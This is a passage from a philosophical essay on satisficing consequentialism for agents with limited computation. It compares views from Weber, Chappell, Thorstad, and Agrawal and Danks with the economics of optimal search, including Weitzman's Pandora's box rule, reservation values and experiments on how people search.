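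Weber does not say what the required ratio should be. He accepts that if €50 is worth giving to save one life, a long series of €50 gifts may be obligatory too, though he expects each gift to hurt more than the last as the donor gets poorer. The ratio also faces an objection that Slater raised against a similar proposal. An agent who hates Bob may find it agonising to walk to the sandbag and easy to walk to the gun. Her hatred raises the burden of the better act, which lowers its ratio and can make the murder permissible. Weber answers that Slater's proposal still contained a ceiling, but dropping the ceiling doesn't stop hatred from counting as a burden. To rule that out, Weber would have to add something like Chappell's requirement of adequate concern.

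### The couch case for an agent short of computation

In all these cases the agent knows what her options are worth, so the objections don't apply to someone who settles only to save computation. On Bradley's couch, such a person has already valued staying put at 100 and getting up at 20. Like a hotel manager who has already looked at both cabins, she has no computation left to save, so she stays put. Mary has none to save either, because she knows what each of her four options will lead to.

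The answer is less reassuring if the agent has not evaluated both options. Simon's satisficer examines them one at a time. Suppose she thinks of getting up first. That option is worth 20, which meets her threshold, so she acts. The outcome worth 100 never happens, as in Bradley's story. She did not know that she was preventing anything, and she had a reason to stop searching, so the prevention is not gratuitous by Rogers's definition. It may still be inappropriate, depending on why she didn't look further.

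An agent who interferes and prevents something better may never have asked what would happen if she did nothing. Unlike most options, doing nothing doesn't require a search. She only has to predict how it will turn out. Suppose interfering is worth 20, and she would have given doing nothing a one in ten chance of being worth 100 and otherwise expected it to be worth less than 20. Checking then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 80 = 8, so skipping the check makes sense only if the time and effort it takes would lose more than 8 in value. This is a fair criticism of many real satisficers, but it concerns the order of search, and the agent can meet it by evaluating doing nothing before any way of interfering. In an unfamiliar situation, the prediction may be as hard as any other, and then she may prevent something better through no fault of her own. A maximizer with the same limits would run the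 same risk.

Another agent suspects that staying put is better but avoids checking, because finding out would take away her excuse for getting up. She behaves just like an honest satisficer, but Bradley's objection applies to her. Whether to check is itself a choice, and she has a rough idea of how good each option is. If checking takes almost no effort and she expects it to lead her to something better, she knowingly takes the worse option by refusing, and limited computation doesn't excuse her. She also differs from an honest satisficer in how she would respond to being told the answer. Simon's chess player would be glad if a friend pointed out a better move, whereas she would prefer the friend to keep quiet.

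An agent can also overstate how long a search would take, telling herself that a check would take all afternoon when it would take five minutes. If this is an honest mistake, the fault lies in her estimate, and some such mistakes are unavoidable because estimating takes work too. If she exaggerates because she wants to get up, she is no better than the agent who avoids checking. Someone who finds it painful to think about an unwelcome option is the counterpart of Slater's Bob-hater. Her reluctance may be a real burden on her will, and Chappell would have to decide how much of it to excuse, but it doesn't count as a computational burden because it doesn't make the calculation any longer. A plea of limited computation is easier to check than a plea of limited willpower, because someone who knows the agent's method can work out roughly how long a search would have taken, but not how hard she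 found it to begin.

### Why demandingness is no help

Defenders of satisficing consequentialism usually say that maximizing is too demanding. If the best use of a comfortable person's money is to give nearly all of it away, a maximizer must say that keeping it is wrong, and many people think morality cannot require that much. Weber describes demandingness in terms of the burdens a theory imposes in the actual world, either in lost welfare or in the effort of complying.

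Neither burden has much to do with computation. The donor may know which gift would do the most good and want permission not to make it, which limited computation does not give her. A computational satisficer may even have to give up everything she owns. If the best act she can find is to give away her savings, limited computation does not excuse her from doing so, since it only allows her to stop looking for a better act.

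The two motives also differ in how they weigh the agent's own burdens. To answer the demandingness objection, a theory has to let those burdens count for more than they would from an impartial point of view. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in a passage Weber quotes, would let each agent give her own interests a "proportionately greater weight". The computational satisficer needs no extra weight, because she can count an hour of searching at its ordinary value, as an hour that she or anyone else could have used for something good. She also avoids an objection that David Sobel raised in 2007 and that Chappell takes seriously. Sobel argued that the poor lose far more when the rich keep their money than the rich would lose by giving it up, so it is unclear why only the rich get to complain of heavy burdens.

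The motives are most alike in a burden that Weber mentions and sets aside, the thinking a person must do to apply a theory. A theory that told people to calculate all day would be tiring to live by, but the remedy would be to let them calculate less, which is a change in the decision procedure. Weber allows that a standard like Slote's might be useful as a procedure that reduces the thinking, though he doubts that it would be the best one. He thinks it fails as an answer to demandingness because the amount of good an act does is a poor guide to how hard the act is. A low standard excuses people from easy acts with wonderful results, and a high one can require agonising acts for slight improvements. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, goes further, arguing that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than the maximizing kind. If Case is right, basic satisficing loses its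 usual motive, but computational satisficing is unaffected.

### A ceiling on compute

Chappell mentions Simon's procedure only to distinguish it from the moral view, and he does not propose a ceiling on calculation. But his rule can be extended in a way he may not accept. Under the extended rule, an act is permissible if the agent expects it to do at least as much good as the act her best available method would have found with up to X units of compute, or with as much as she actually used if that is more.

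The phrase "her best available method" is needed because Chappell compares an act with everything the agent *could* do at a given level of effort, which is too strict when the limited resource is computation. In every chess position, writing down the best move is a very short calculation that gives the right answer. The player can't be at fault for missing it, since she has no way to know which move to write.

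Chappell's way of setting X carries over fairly well. X would be the amount of checking that a person with adequate concern for those affected would be willing to do. Someone choosing a sandwich may check nothing, while a nurse about to give an unfamiliar dose has to look it up. This rules out the failures described above. A person with adequate concern asks what will happen if she does nothing, and she does not avoid finding out. Overestimating the effort that checking takes does not lower X.

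The extension has a weakness that Chappell's original lacks. His ceiling protects the agent from excessive demands, but calculation often takes no willpower, as when a computer runs overnight while its owner sleeps. Calculation still has drawbacks, such as delay and losing the machine for other uses, but an act consequentialist already counts those among the consequences, so she has a reason to stop searching without any ceiling. The ceiling could still have the narrower role of marking the point below which she deserves blame for not checking.

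Slater's objection also applies here. Suppose X is zero, 5 units of compute would find an act worth 10, and 6 units would find one worth 10,000. If the agent could not have foreseen the jump, it is hard to blame her for stopping at 5. If she could have, because she knew that her method was one step from finishing, then stopping looks much like leaving the second child in the building, and the ceiling permits it. Weber's ratio would forbid it by requiring another unit of search whenever the expected gain per unit is high enough. For personal sacrifice, Weber has to leave the required ratio open, because it depends on how far an agent's own burdens should excuse her. Compute needs no such allowance, so the ratio can be set to the value of a unit of compute in its best other use. A maximizer would accept the resulting rule, because it requires the agent to keep searching for as long as she expects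 the next unit of compute to gain more than it would in that other use.

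## Does a good-enough choice count as right, or only as a sensible place to stop thinking?

An agent can stop searching at the right moment and still choose a worse act than another she could have performed. A sensible way of deciding sometimes leads to an act that looks irrational, which Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality. In his example, a hotel guest satisfices sensibly and books a room that she would probably give up if someone showed her how it compared with one she had passed over. He judges both her method and her booking by what she could expect beforehand, not by how the room turned out.

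In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote that, when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid this paradox, and he compares three ways of doing so. On the first, an act is rational whenever a rational procedure led to it. On the second, the standard for acts drops from the best to the good enough, as in satisficing consequentialism. On the third, which is Thorstad's own view, acts and procedures must each meet a separate maximizing standard. He doesn't distinguish "rational" from "right" here, since on many accounts an agent's reasons, taken together, determine both.

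Pettit distinguished two ways to read "do what has the best consequences", as a standard for assessing acts or as an instruction about how to deliberate. Someone who accepts it only as a standard for acts can choose by any method that works, including satisficing. The hotel guest seems to deliberate well and still fall short of that standard, and the three views differ over whether this is possible.

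### Acts that inherit their status from a procedure

The idea that a good procedure makes its result rational comes from Simon. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals within the limits of her situation, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". His example of a substantive problem was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods determine the correct answer, whether or not the shopper can work it out. The shortest route for a salesman who must visit many cities is also well defined, and checking every route would eventually find it. But Simon pointed out that the number of routes soon becomes too large for any computer to check. For such problems, he thought, a theory of rationality should be about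 efficient methods of finding good solutions.

Thorstad calls this approach the way of indirection and says most researchers on bounded rationality have followed Simon in accepting it. On this view, if satisficing was an appropriate way to choose a hotel, then booking the room was rational, and there is no paradox.

He objects that the approach forces us to give the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five, because they replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and subtract.

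In the bat-and-ball puzzle, working out the price is separate from deciding whether to check a quick answer. A person can accept a bad answer or waste effort checking a good one. The only way to avoid ever accepting a bad answer is to check everything, which would be a poor use of a limited mind. Thorstad argues that people who get the puzzle wrong have a sensible policy on checking. They take longer and feel less sure than they do with a similar puzzle that has no tempting wrong answer, so they have some sense of the risk. They also tend not to make the mistake when the experimenter changes the numbers. If someone bets money on ten cents, Thorstad wants to say that the bet and the reasoning behind it were irrational, even though the person's policy on checking was not. He argues that on Simon's view, the sensible policy would make all of it rational.

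The example is open to doubt, because checking takes only a few seconds. A ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20. Someone who senses a risk of error, has money at stake and still doesn't check may be managing her thinking badly, in which case Simon's followers can call the bet irrational too. But Thorstad needs only one case in which a sensible policy for checking misses a bad shortcut, and any policy short of checking everything will miss some.

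A follower of Simon could say instead that whether an act is rational depends on the reasoning that directly produced it, not on the policy that let the reasoning stand. The bet is then irrational because the reasoning was bad. This gets the example right, but only by admitting that bad reasoning doesn't become rational just because a rational policy allowed it. Simon's follower would then have to explain why acts differ from reasoning in this respect.

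### A lower standard for acts

Thorstad imagines a shopper choosing among artisanal vinegars. She can easily pick an affordable one with the right flavour, but if only the best choice is rational, she must either spend half an hour deciding or run a serious risk of choosing wrongly. Satisficing consequentialism seems to solve her problem, since it counts any sufficiently good bottle as a right choice. By the same standard, the hotel guest's room is good enough, so neither her deliberation nor her booking was irrational.

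The best-known case Thorstad criticises is Slote's home-seller, who asks a satisfactory price although she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty. Satisficing consequentialists must count this as permissible. Thorstad suspects that people who sympathise with her haven't fully imagined that the higher price has no drawbacks. If it has none, she is turning down money she could at least give to charity.

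This is a good objection to the moral view, but the seller isn't short of computation. Someone who lowered the standard just to accommodate limited agents could apply the lower standard only when the agent hasn't identified a better option, and would then tell the seller to take the money. The drawback is that whether an act was right would depend partly on what the agent had worked out, not just on how good its consequences were.

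Thorstad also points out that people withdraw many of these choices when someone shows them the error. A person who has borrowed too much or booked the wrong room may say that she thought about it sensibly, but she won't insist that the choice was rational and should stand. He argues that if the choice was right because it was good enough, she should stick to it.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because once she learns of the better option she faces a new choice and, like Simon's chess player, can change her mind without admitting that she was wrong before. Satisficers have a harder time explaining why someone would look back on a choice she can no longer change and say she got it wrong. Thorstad's other example of an error people withdraw is the judgement that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. This doesn't help him much, because a satisficer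 doesn't need to count a judgement that cannot be true as good enough.

Thorstad's most serious case is a mother who borrows too much. He cites research suggesting that poor people face so many urgent problems that they may reasonably spend most of their attention on the short term, and so end up with too much debt. The mother is busy at work and worried about food, schooling and electricity bills. She takes a loan she can't repay, and the family loses its home. Thorstad thinks she is blameworthy, at least in the eyes of her family, and infers that she acted irrationally, since otherwise there would be nothing to blame her for.

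Satisficing consequentialists can largely agree with him, because a loan that costs a family its home is hardly good enough. They would have to call the loan right only if they judged acts by expected value and it had looked good enough beforehand. The example is harder for Simon's followers to accommodate, because they must call the loan rational if the mother divided her attention sensibly. But many people would not blame her. Thorstad himself writes in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024) that he blames "attitudes rather than agents", because people could often have avoided an irrational attitude only by inquiring irrationally. If the same is true of acts, the loan can be irrational even though the mother deserves no blame, but then her family's blame is no longer evidence that it was irrational.

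Another problem with lowering the standard to cope with limited computation is that the lower standard may be no easier to meet. Suppose any chess move that keeps a won position won is good enough. In a difficult position, perhaps only one of thirty legal moves does that, and a player who can't find the best move may be just as unable to find a good-enough one. The lower standard helps the vinegar shopper only because good vinegars are common and easy to recognise.

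### Separate standards for acts and procedures

Thorstad keeps the maximizing standard and applies it directly to acts, to ways of deliberating, and to ways of choosing how to deliberate, an approach he calls level separation. Booking a room is rational if no other booking has a higher expected value, and choosing a room by satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing has a higher expected value. The verdicts can differ because an hour spent comparing hotels counts against a method of choosing but does not make any of the rooms worse.

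The hotel guest therefore used a rational method to make an irrational booking. Thorstad thinks Knight's paradox tempts people because philosophers usually ask about acts, and saying only that a limited person acted irrationally hides the fact that she decided sensibly. He wants theorists to pay at least as much attention to procedures as to acts. He gives the example of some egalitarians who think it unjust for people to lose their homes unless their own irrational choices are to blame. For them, whether the evicted mother has a claim to housing depends on whether they judge the loan or the way she divided her attention.

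Thorstad's view doesn't require people to calculate the expected value of every act, which he accepts is usually a bad way to choose. In Pettit's terms, he treats "do what has the best consequences" as a standard, but he applies it to deliberation as well as to acts.

This can leave an agent with standards she cannot meet at the same time. Jeremy Shipley raises the point in Syndicate's symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry under Bounds*. His example is a magistrate dealing with harmful hate speech, who cannot both perform the best act and follow the best general principle. The conflict is less troubling for an agent who satisfices to save computation. Until she knows which option is best, she can act on the standard for acts only by following a good procedure, and once she knows, she no longer needs to satisfice.

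Z Quanbeck objects, in the same Syndicate discussion, that a maximizing standard for deliberation is extremely demanding. A person who spends an evening on celebrity gossip could have spent it finding out how to do the most good. Few of the shortcuts that Thorstad hopes to defend will be the best use of anyone's mind, even if they serve a person's own goals well. Thorstad admits that on any maximizing theory, consequentialist or not, agents will often act wrongly when they have many options that are hard to assess. He replies that good options are often easy to find, and that someone who treats rightness as a matter of degree can call such acts fairly right. This last reply brings him quite close to the satisficers. An act that is nearly the best would be almost fully right, but there would be no threshold above which improvements stop mattering.

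### An act that nobody could find

On Thorstad's standard, a chess player who misses the best move acts wrongly even if no human could have found it. Someone who finds this absurd can appeal to Simon, who saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure could find with an acceptable amount of computing.

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) gives a related argument from the principle that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. Howard-Snyder cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, even though some sequence of moves would defeat him and nothing stops her from making each of them. Similarly, she argues, people cannot produce the best consequences available to them, although they could perform the act that would produce them. Thorstad is vulnerable to this argument because he uses the same principle in *Inquiry under bounds (Part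 5)* to excuse people from methods of calculation that are beyond them. If a chess player has no duty to do the calculation, it would be odd for her to have a duty to make the move that only the calculation would reveal.

Thorstad could answer that the two differ in the way that matters. The player can't do the calculation, but she can move the right bishop to the right square, which seems to satisfy the principle as it stands. Howard-Snyder's target was objective consequentialism, the view that we always ought to do what will in fact have the best consequences. Andrić (2016) examines her argument together with two objections by Erik Carlson. In a book chapter, Andrić argues that objective consequentialism is compatible with "ought" implies "can", but in another chapter he argues that the considerations behind the principle still count against the theory. A published comment on Howard-Snyder's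 paper, also titled *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, reaches a similar conclusion about a version of the theory that covers only actions we can perform.

Consequentialists often respond to such worries by judging acts by their expected value instead of their actual value. This works when an agent lacks facts, as with the snow on the relief agency's mountain road, but not when she lacks the computation to use them. The chess player already has all the facts, so the move best supported by her evidence is still the one she can't find. A standard that fits her must account for what she can work out as well as what she knows.

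The best reply to Thorstad is to define the right act as the one an agent would reach by the best procedure she can carry out. This is much closer to Simon's procedural rationality than to satisficing consequentialism, because it sets no fixed level that counts as good enough. It also keeps the ranking of acts, since judging search procedures requires some way of comparing the solutions they find, and the best act still ranks highest on any such scale even when it can't be computed. Someone who takes this view can say that the best act is better than the one she chose and deny only that she had a duty to perform it. If Thorstad accepted that rightness comes in degrees, he could say nearly the same, though they would still disagree about whether to call the act she chose wrong.

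### One decision under the three views

In a hypothetical case, a coordinator has one convoy after a flood and forty possible plans for it. She has all the information needed to calculate how many people each plan would reach, but each calculation takes an hour, and every hour of delay leaves another 20 people without supplies. Her agency tells her to take the first plan that reaches 500 people. The third plan she examines would reach 520 if the convoy left at once. From experience, she gives the next plan a one in twenty chance of reaching 700 and otherwise expects no improvement. Another hour would therefore gain 0.05 × 180 = 9 people on average and lose 20, so she sends the convoy. A week later, a colleague works through the remaining plans and finds that plan 26 would have reached 700.

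| View | Was sending the convoy by plan 3 right? | Praise and blame | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act inherits its status from the procedure | Yes, because she decided appropriately | She deserves praise for the decision and no blame | She may be sad about the 180 people but has nothing to reproach herself for |
| A good-enough act is right | Yes, because 520 is more than 500 | She deserves no blame, however she chose the plan | She has no wrong act to regret |
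| Level separation | No, because her files supported plan 26 | She deserves praise for how she decided, though not for the act itself | She can regret the act but not her decision to stop searching |

Level separation leaves blame partly open. If we follow Thorstad's 2022 argument about the mother, the people the convoy missed might be entitled to blame the coordinator for the act. If we follow his later remark about attitudes and agents, we would criticise her choice of plan but not her, which seems much fairer.

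The views diverge further if the colleague brings plan 26 before the convoy leaves. Simon's followers will say ignoring him is not appropriate deliberation, and Thorstad will say plan 26 is the better act, so both will tell the coordinator to switch. A satisficing consequentialist who keeps the standard at 500 has to let her send the convoy by plan 3, which leaves 180 people without supplies for no reason.

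Or suppose she had drawn plan 26 out of a hat. On Thorstad's view she would have acted rightly but decided badly, while on Simon's view the act would have been irrational despite its result. Thorstad's description seems more accurate, because it lets us be glad about the act and still ask her never to choose that way again.

If the files had lacked a report on a bridge that plan 26 depended on, Thorstad could call the coordinator's original choice right, because nothing in her evidence would have favoured plan 26. So he lets missing facts change his verdict on the act, but lets missing computation change only his verdict on the procedure. Someone who thinks that being unable to do an hour of calculation excuses her as much as not having a report will prefer to judge her as Simon would.

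### Maxims that an agent can override

In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, the cognitive scientist Mayank Agrawal and the philosopher David Danks develop the procedural side in more detail. They assume for the sake of argument that act consequentialism gives the correct criterion of rightness, and ask how people with limited minds should decide. They recommend following moral maxims, such as "do no harm", which approximate the criterion in most situations. A chess player uses principles in much the same way, normally trying to control the centre of the board but giving it up if she sees a forced checkmate.

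An agent should override a maxim when two conditions hold. She must expect to gain more by thinking about whether to override it than the thinking costs, and the thinking must then favour overriding it. Suppose that following the maxim is worth 0, and that breaking it is equally likely to be worth 2*N* or −2*N*. If she thinks the matter through, she will break the maxim in the good case and keep it in the bad one, so thinking is worth

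½ × 2*N* + ½ × 0 = *N*

She should deliberate if *N* is greater than what she would lose by deliberating. For a small matter it won't be, so she should follow the maxim without further thought. If a friend who has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone asks where his weapon is, the stakes easily justify thinking about whether to lie.

Agrawal and Danks use these conditions to answer two standard objections to rule consequentialism, the views that judge acts by rules with good consequences. An agent who follows their procedure will break a rule when she can see that doing so would do more good, and she doesn't have to work out the consequences of every act. Her maxims are part of how she decides, so a defender of level separation can accept them too. That defender can say that she will sometimes act wrongly by a small margin because finding the better act wasn't worth the effort.

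They introduce rule consequentialism with an example from W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001. Ross thought it far from obvious that one should break the promise. The two conditions don't support him, because his agent already knows both numbers. Keeping the promise would save her no thinking, and breaking it would produce one more unit of good. Maxims support keeping a promise only when the agent hasn't yet worked out what breaking it would achieve.

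The procedure also requires the agent to estimate the stakes roughly before she deliberates. If she mistakes a grave matter for a trivial one, following her maxim can lead to disaster. Agrawal and Danks say that people approximate the comparison between the value of thinking and the effort it takes, rather than calculating it. This is meant to keep the comparison from becoming another intractable problem. They cite evidence that people adjust how much they deliberate to the stakes in learning tasks, probability judgements and, more anecdotally, chess. That makes the proposal believable for familiar kinds of decision, but it is less reassuring about rare moral emergencies, where people have had little chance to learn how much thought a choice deserves.

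## Can the cost of thinking fix what counts as good enough?

The relief agency told its coordinator to take the first plan that reached 500 people, and nobody has yet given a reason for that number. Bradley complained more generally that if the threshold for a good-enough act varies with the situation, satisficing consequentialists owe an account of what sets it. For an agent who settles for a good-enough option to save computation, the time and effort the computation takes are an obvious candidate. If looking at options took no time or effort, she would look at all of them, and if each look took more time and effort than any option could be worth, she would take the first one or none. Economists who study search have worked out where she should stop between these extremes.

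### What one more look is worth

Suppose an agent examines options one at a time. Each look costs *c* and tells her exactly what one option is worth. She knows how common the different values are, and she can go back to any option she has seen. If the best so far is worth *y* and the next turns out to be worth X, the look gains her X − *y* when X is higher and nothing when it is lower. Writing E for the expected value, another look is worth taking when

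E[max(X − *y*, 0)] > *c*

The left side shrinks as *y* rises, because a good option is hard to beat. At some value *r*, the look gains exactly what it costs:

*c* = E[max(X − *r*, 0)]

This *r* is the reservation value. An agent should keep looking while her best option so far is worth less than *r*, and stop once she finds one worth more. She behaves just as Simon described, except that her aspiration level comes from an equation.

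Let every value between 0 and 1 be equally likely, and let each look cost 0.02. A new option beats *r* with probability 1 − *r*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. The equation becomes

(1 − *r*)² / 2 = 0.02

which gives *r* = 0.80. One option in five is worth that much, so she looks at five on average and pays 0.10. The options that pass lie evenly between 0.80 and 1, so the one she takes is worth 0.90 on average, and she comes out with 0.80. This equals the standard for a good reason. An agent holding an option worth exactly *r* doesn't care whether she keeps it or starts a fresh search, so a fresh search must also be worth *r*.

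Someone who evaluated fifty options and took the best would gain about 0.98 but lose 1.00 by evaluating them, leaving her slightly worse off than if she had never started. She would do better to decide beforehand how many to evaluate. The best number is six, for a net gain of about 0.74, but she would then evaluate all six even if the second were worth 0.97. The table shows the results for other standards, assuming there are plenty of options.

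| Standard | Looks on average | Average value accepted | Cost of looking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

In this model, satisficing at the right level is maximizing, once the maximizer counts the cost of looking. No other method does better. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a new interpretation of the search rule, almost forty years after economists first had the rule. Their interpretation replaces the cost of looking with a cap on the rewards. The average amount by which an option exceeds 0.80, counting options that fall short as zero, is exactly 0.02. So charging 0.02 for a look is equivalent, on average, to letting the agent look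 for free and give up whatever the option is worth above 0.80, whether or not she takes it. No agent can then keep more than 0.80. An agent who sees an option worth 0.95 and passes it up does worse, because she gives up 0.15 that she never received. The satisficer avoids this loss by stopping at the first option above 0.80.

### Options that are not alike

Options differ in how promising they look and in how much they cost to investigate. Weitzman (1979) solved this more general problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. He imagined Pandora facing closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and odds of holding different rewards. She may open as many as she likes but keeps only one reward. Weitzman proved that she should work out a reservation value (he called it a reservation price) for each box separately, open the boxes in order from highest value to lowest, and stop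 when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

The order this gives can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make something and can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Interest is 10 percent a period. On its own, alpha is worth an expected 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet the company does slightly better by developing omega first, with an expected 56.3 against 55.9. If omega works, the company can stop there, whereas if it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will still want to try omega. Omega's reservation value is about 58 and alpha's is about 56, so ranking them by reservation value correctly puts omega first.

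A reservation value depends only on a box's good outcomes. Making the poor rewards even poorer doesn't change it, because Pandora never has to keep a reward she has seen and disliked. A foundation with one grant to give and several programmes to investigate would, by Pandora's rule, often look into the long shot first. Her standard also falls as she searches, because she opens the boxes with the highest reservation values first. Simon's aspiration level also falls when a search goes badly, but that is because his agent learns that good options are rarer than she thought, whereas Pandora knows the odds from the start.

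When a box holds either a reward R, with probability *p*, or nothing, the reservation value is R − *c*/*p*. The convoy coordinator faced roughly this situation. She gave the next plan a one in twenty chance of reaching 700 people, and each hour's delay left 20 without supplies, so her reservation value was 700 − 20/0.05 = 300. If those odds held from the start, her agency's threshold of 500 was too high. The threshold did no harm that day, because the plan she found reached 520. But if her first plan had reached 400, the agency's instruction would have kept her calculating while people went without supplies.

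### What the model takes for granted

The coordinator knew her odds from experience. Someone searching in an unfamiliar place may not know how common good options are, so each option she examines also teaches her something about the rest. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam 1999) shows that simple reservation values still give the best strategy for a large class of ways of learning. The assumption that the agent knows the odds therefore matters less than it first appears, though she still needs some beliefs to start from.

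Weitzman's proof also requires that the options be independent and that the agent examine an option before taking it. Hotels near a conference centre are not independent, because if the first three are expensive, the fourth probably is too. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped the second condition and found that both the order of the search and when it stops may change. People often take an option unexamined, as when they follow a friend's recommendation, and then it matters a great deal how bad the bad outcomes are.

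The model also fits the chess player poorly because one look at a move gives her only a rough estimate of its value, which improves the further she follows it, whereas one look at a hotel tells the traveller more or less what it is worth. Weitzman calls this pay-as-you-go research and lists it among the things he left out, along with uncertain search costs and a fixed deadline. He calls many of his assumptions unrealistic and says that the rule "does not readily generalize". Without the rule, an agent would have to work backwards from every possible state of the search, a calculation that Weitzman expected to be unmanageable unless there were very few boxes.

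### What is an hour of thought worth?

The equation also requires *c* and X to be on one scale, which is its most troublesome assumption for a consequentialist. Weitzman converts every cost and reward into money, although he remarks that the cost of looking for a job presumably includes a psychic component. The coordinator could measure both an hour's delay and a better plan by the number of people supplied. A foundation officer who could spend another evening comparing two clinics has no shared unit like that. She would give up rest and time with her children for a gain in strangers' health. To find *c*, she has to value the evening in units of good done.

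The cost of a look, *c*, determines the standard. When values lie evenly between 0 and 1, the reservation value is 1 − √(2*c*), so a cost of 0.005 sets the standard at 0.90, a cost of 0.02 sets it at 0.80, and a cost of 0.08 sets it at 0.60. Anyone who prefers a particular standard can therefore work backwards to the cost that would justify it. If agents could choose the cost themselves, it would explain nothing, and Bradley could ask his question again about the cost.

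A consequentialist can reply that the agent doesn't choose the cost of thinking. An hour of thought costs whatever good the hour would have done in its best other use, and when that other use is thinking about something else, the cost follows from how much time there is. Suppose an official has two decisions to make and time to examine about fifteen options in total. In the first decision, the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second matters four times as much, so its values run from 0 to 4. Her best plan is to accept the first option she finds worth at least 0.80 in the first decision and at least 3.60 in the second. She will then examine five options for the first and ten for the second, on average. At those standards, examining one more option adds an expected 0.02 in either decision, so 0.02 is the cost of examining an option.

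She did have to choose the figure of four, though. If one decision is about a playground and the other about a hostel for homeless people, somebody else might think the hostel matters sixteen times as much. The best plan would then be three looks for the playground and twelve for the hostel, and the standard for the playground would drop from 0.80 to 0.67. This moves the arbitrariness from the threshold to the comparison of the two goods. That is an improvement, because consequentialists already have to compare goods to rank acts, so they need no further judgement to set the standard. But it doesn't help someone who took up satisficing because, like Simon's job-seeker, she had no common scale for the things she cared about.

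The agent also loses fairly little if she misjudges how much each look reduces her payoff, provided she isn't wildly wrong. Suppose a look really reduces it by 0.02. If she thinks the reduction is four times as large, she sets her standard at 0.60, and if she thinks it is a quarter as large, she sets it at 0.90. Either way she ends up with 0.75 instead of 0.80.

A person can also cheat by giving her own time extra weight. If she counts her evening at ten times its impartial value, *c* rises from 0.02 to 0.20 and her standard falls to about 0.37. She would say that she stopped because more thinking wasn't worth the time, but most of *c* now comes from the extra weight. Scheffler might allow her that weight, but limited computation supports only the standard of 0.80.

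### Do people search this way?

In *Search and Satisficing*, the economists Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people behave as if they had a reservation value. Students at New York University chose among sums of money, which was difficult because each sum appeared as a string of additions and subtractions written out in words. The number of options varied (10, 20 or 40), as did the length of the strings (three operations or seven). Most options were worth only a few dollars and a few were worth much more, and the students saw a graph of the odds beforehand. They had as long as they liked to choose, and the experimenters paid them the value of their choices in two rounds picked at random.

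The 22 students in this version missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds. On average they gave up $3.12 a round, or 17 percent of the most they could have had.

| Options | Missed the best: short sums | Missed the best: long sums | Estimated standard: short sums | Estimated standard: long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $11.73 | $8.39 |
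| 40 | 29% | 65% | $16.38 | $10.39 |

Final choices could not show how the students searched, so Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students. The computer picked a moment within two minutes, kept it secret until the round ended, and paid for whatever option the student had selected then. Students therefore had a reason to keep their current favourite selected, and the computer recorded every switch. They nearly always switched to something worth more, as people do who evaluate one option at a time. Most also kept searching while their favourite was below a certain cutoff value and stopped once it was above. Using one cutoff for each type of round correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to continue or stop for short sums and 78 percent for long ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A rule of stopping after a set time fitted badly, since students who found a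 valuable option first tended to finish quickly.

So the students did satisfice, but it is less clear whether they did so at the right level. Their standards fell when the sums got longer, as the equation requires, because each look took more effort. But they also rose with the number of options, which does not affect the standard in the equation. If the students in the first version were searching optimally, and a dollar meant the same to them throughout, then reading a short sum must have taken about 32 cents' worth of effort when there were ten on the screen, 21 cents' worth when there were twenty and 6 cents' worth when there were forty. This is very hard to believe, because the sums were equally difficult in all three cases.

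In the second version, a selection made late in the two minutes was less likely to be the one that counted, so the best standard fell as time passed. The researchers found no sign that the students lowered theirs. They suggest that people satisfice by a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. In ordinary life, where people aren't given a graph of the odds, looking longer when there is more to choose from is a sensible way to find out what is available. The students may have brought that habit to the experiment.

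The subjects in Brown, Flinn and Schotter's *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (2011) searched for the best wage. The optimal standard stayed the same throughout, but they lowered theirs sharply as the search went on. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. They were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and the way they decided when to stop combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Together, the experiments give much stronger support to Simon's description of how people search than to the idea that people have worked out the right level. An economist or a consequentialist could still recommend the equation to someone who wanted to do better.

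### Deciding how to decide

Anyone who follows that recommendation has to estimate the odds, the cost of a look and the stakes. To decide how much thought to give these estimates, she would need a standard for choosing standards, and finding that would take more thought again. Thorstad illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can deliberate about this in various ways, she can choose among those ways carefully or carelessly, and so on upwards. If she has to solve each higher problem before the one below it, she will never save anything.

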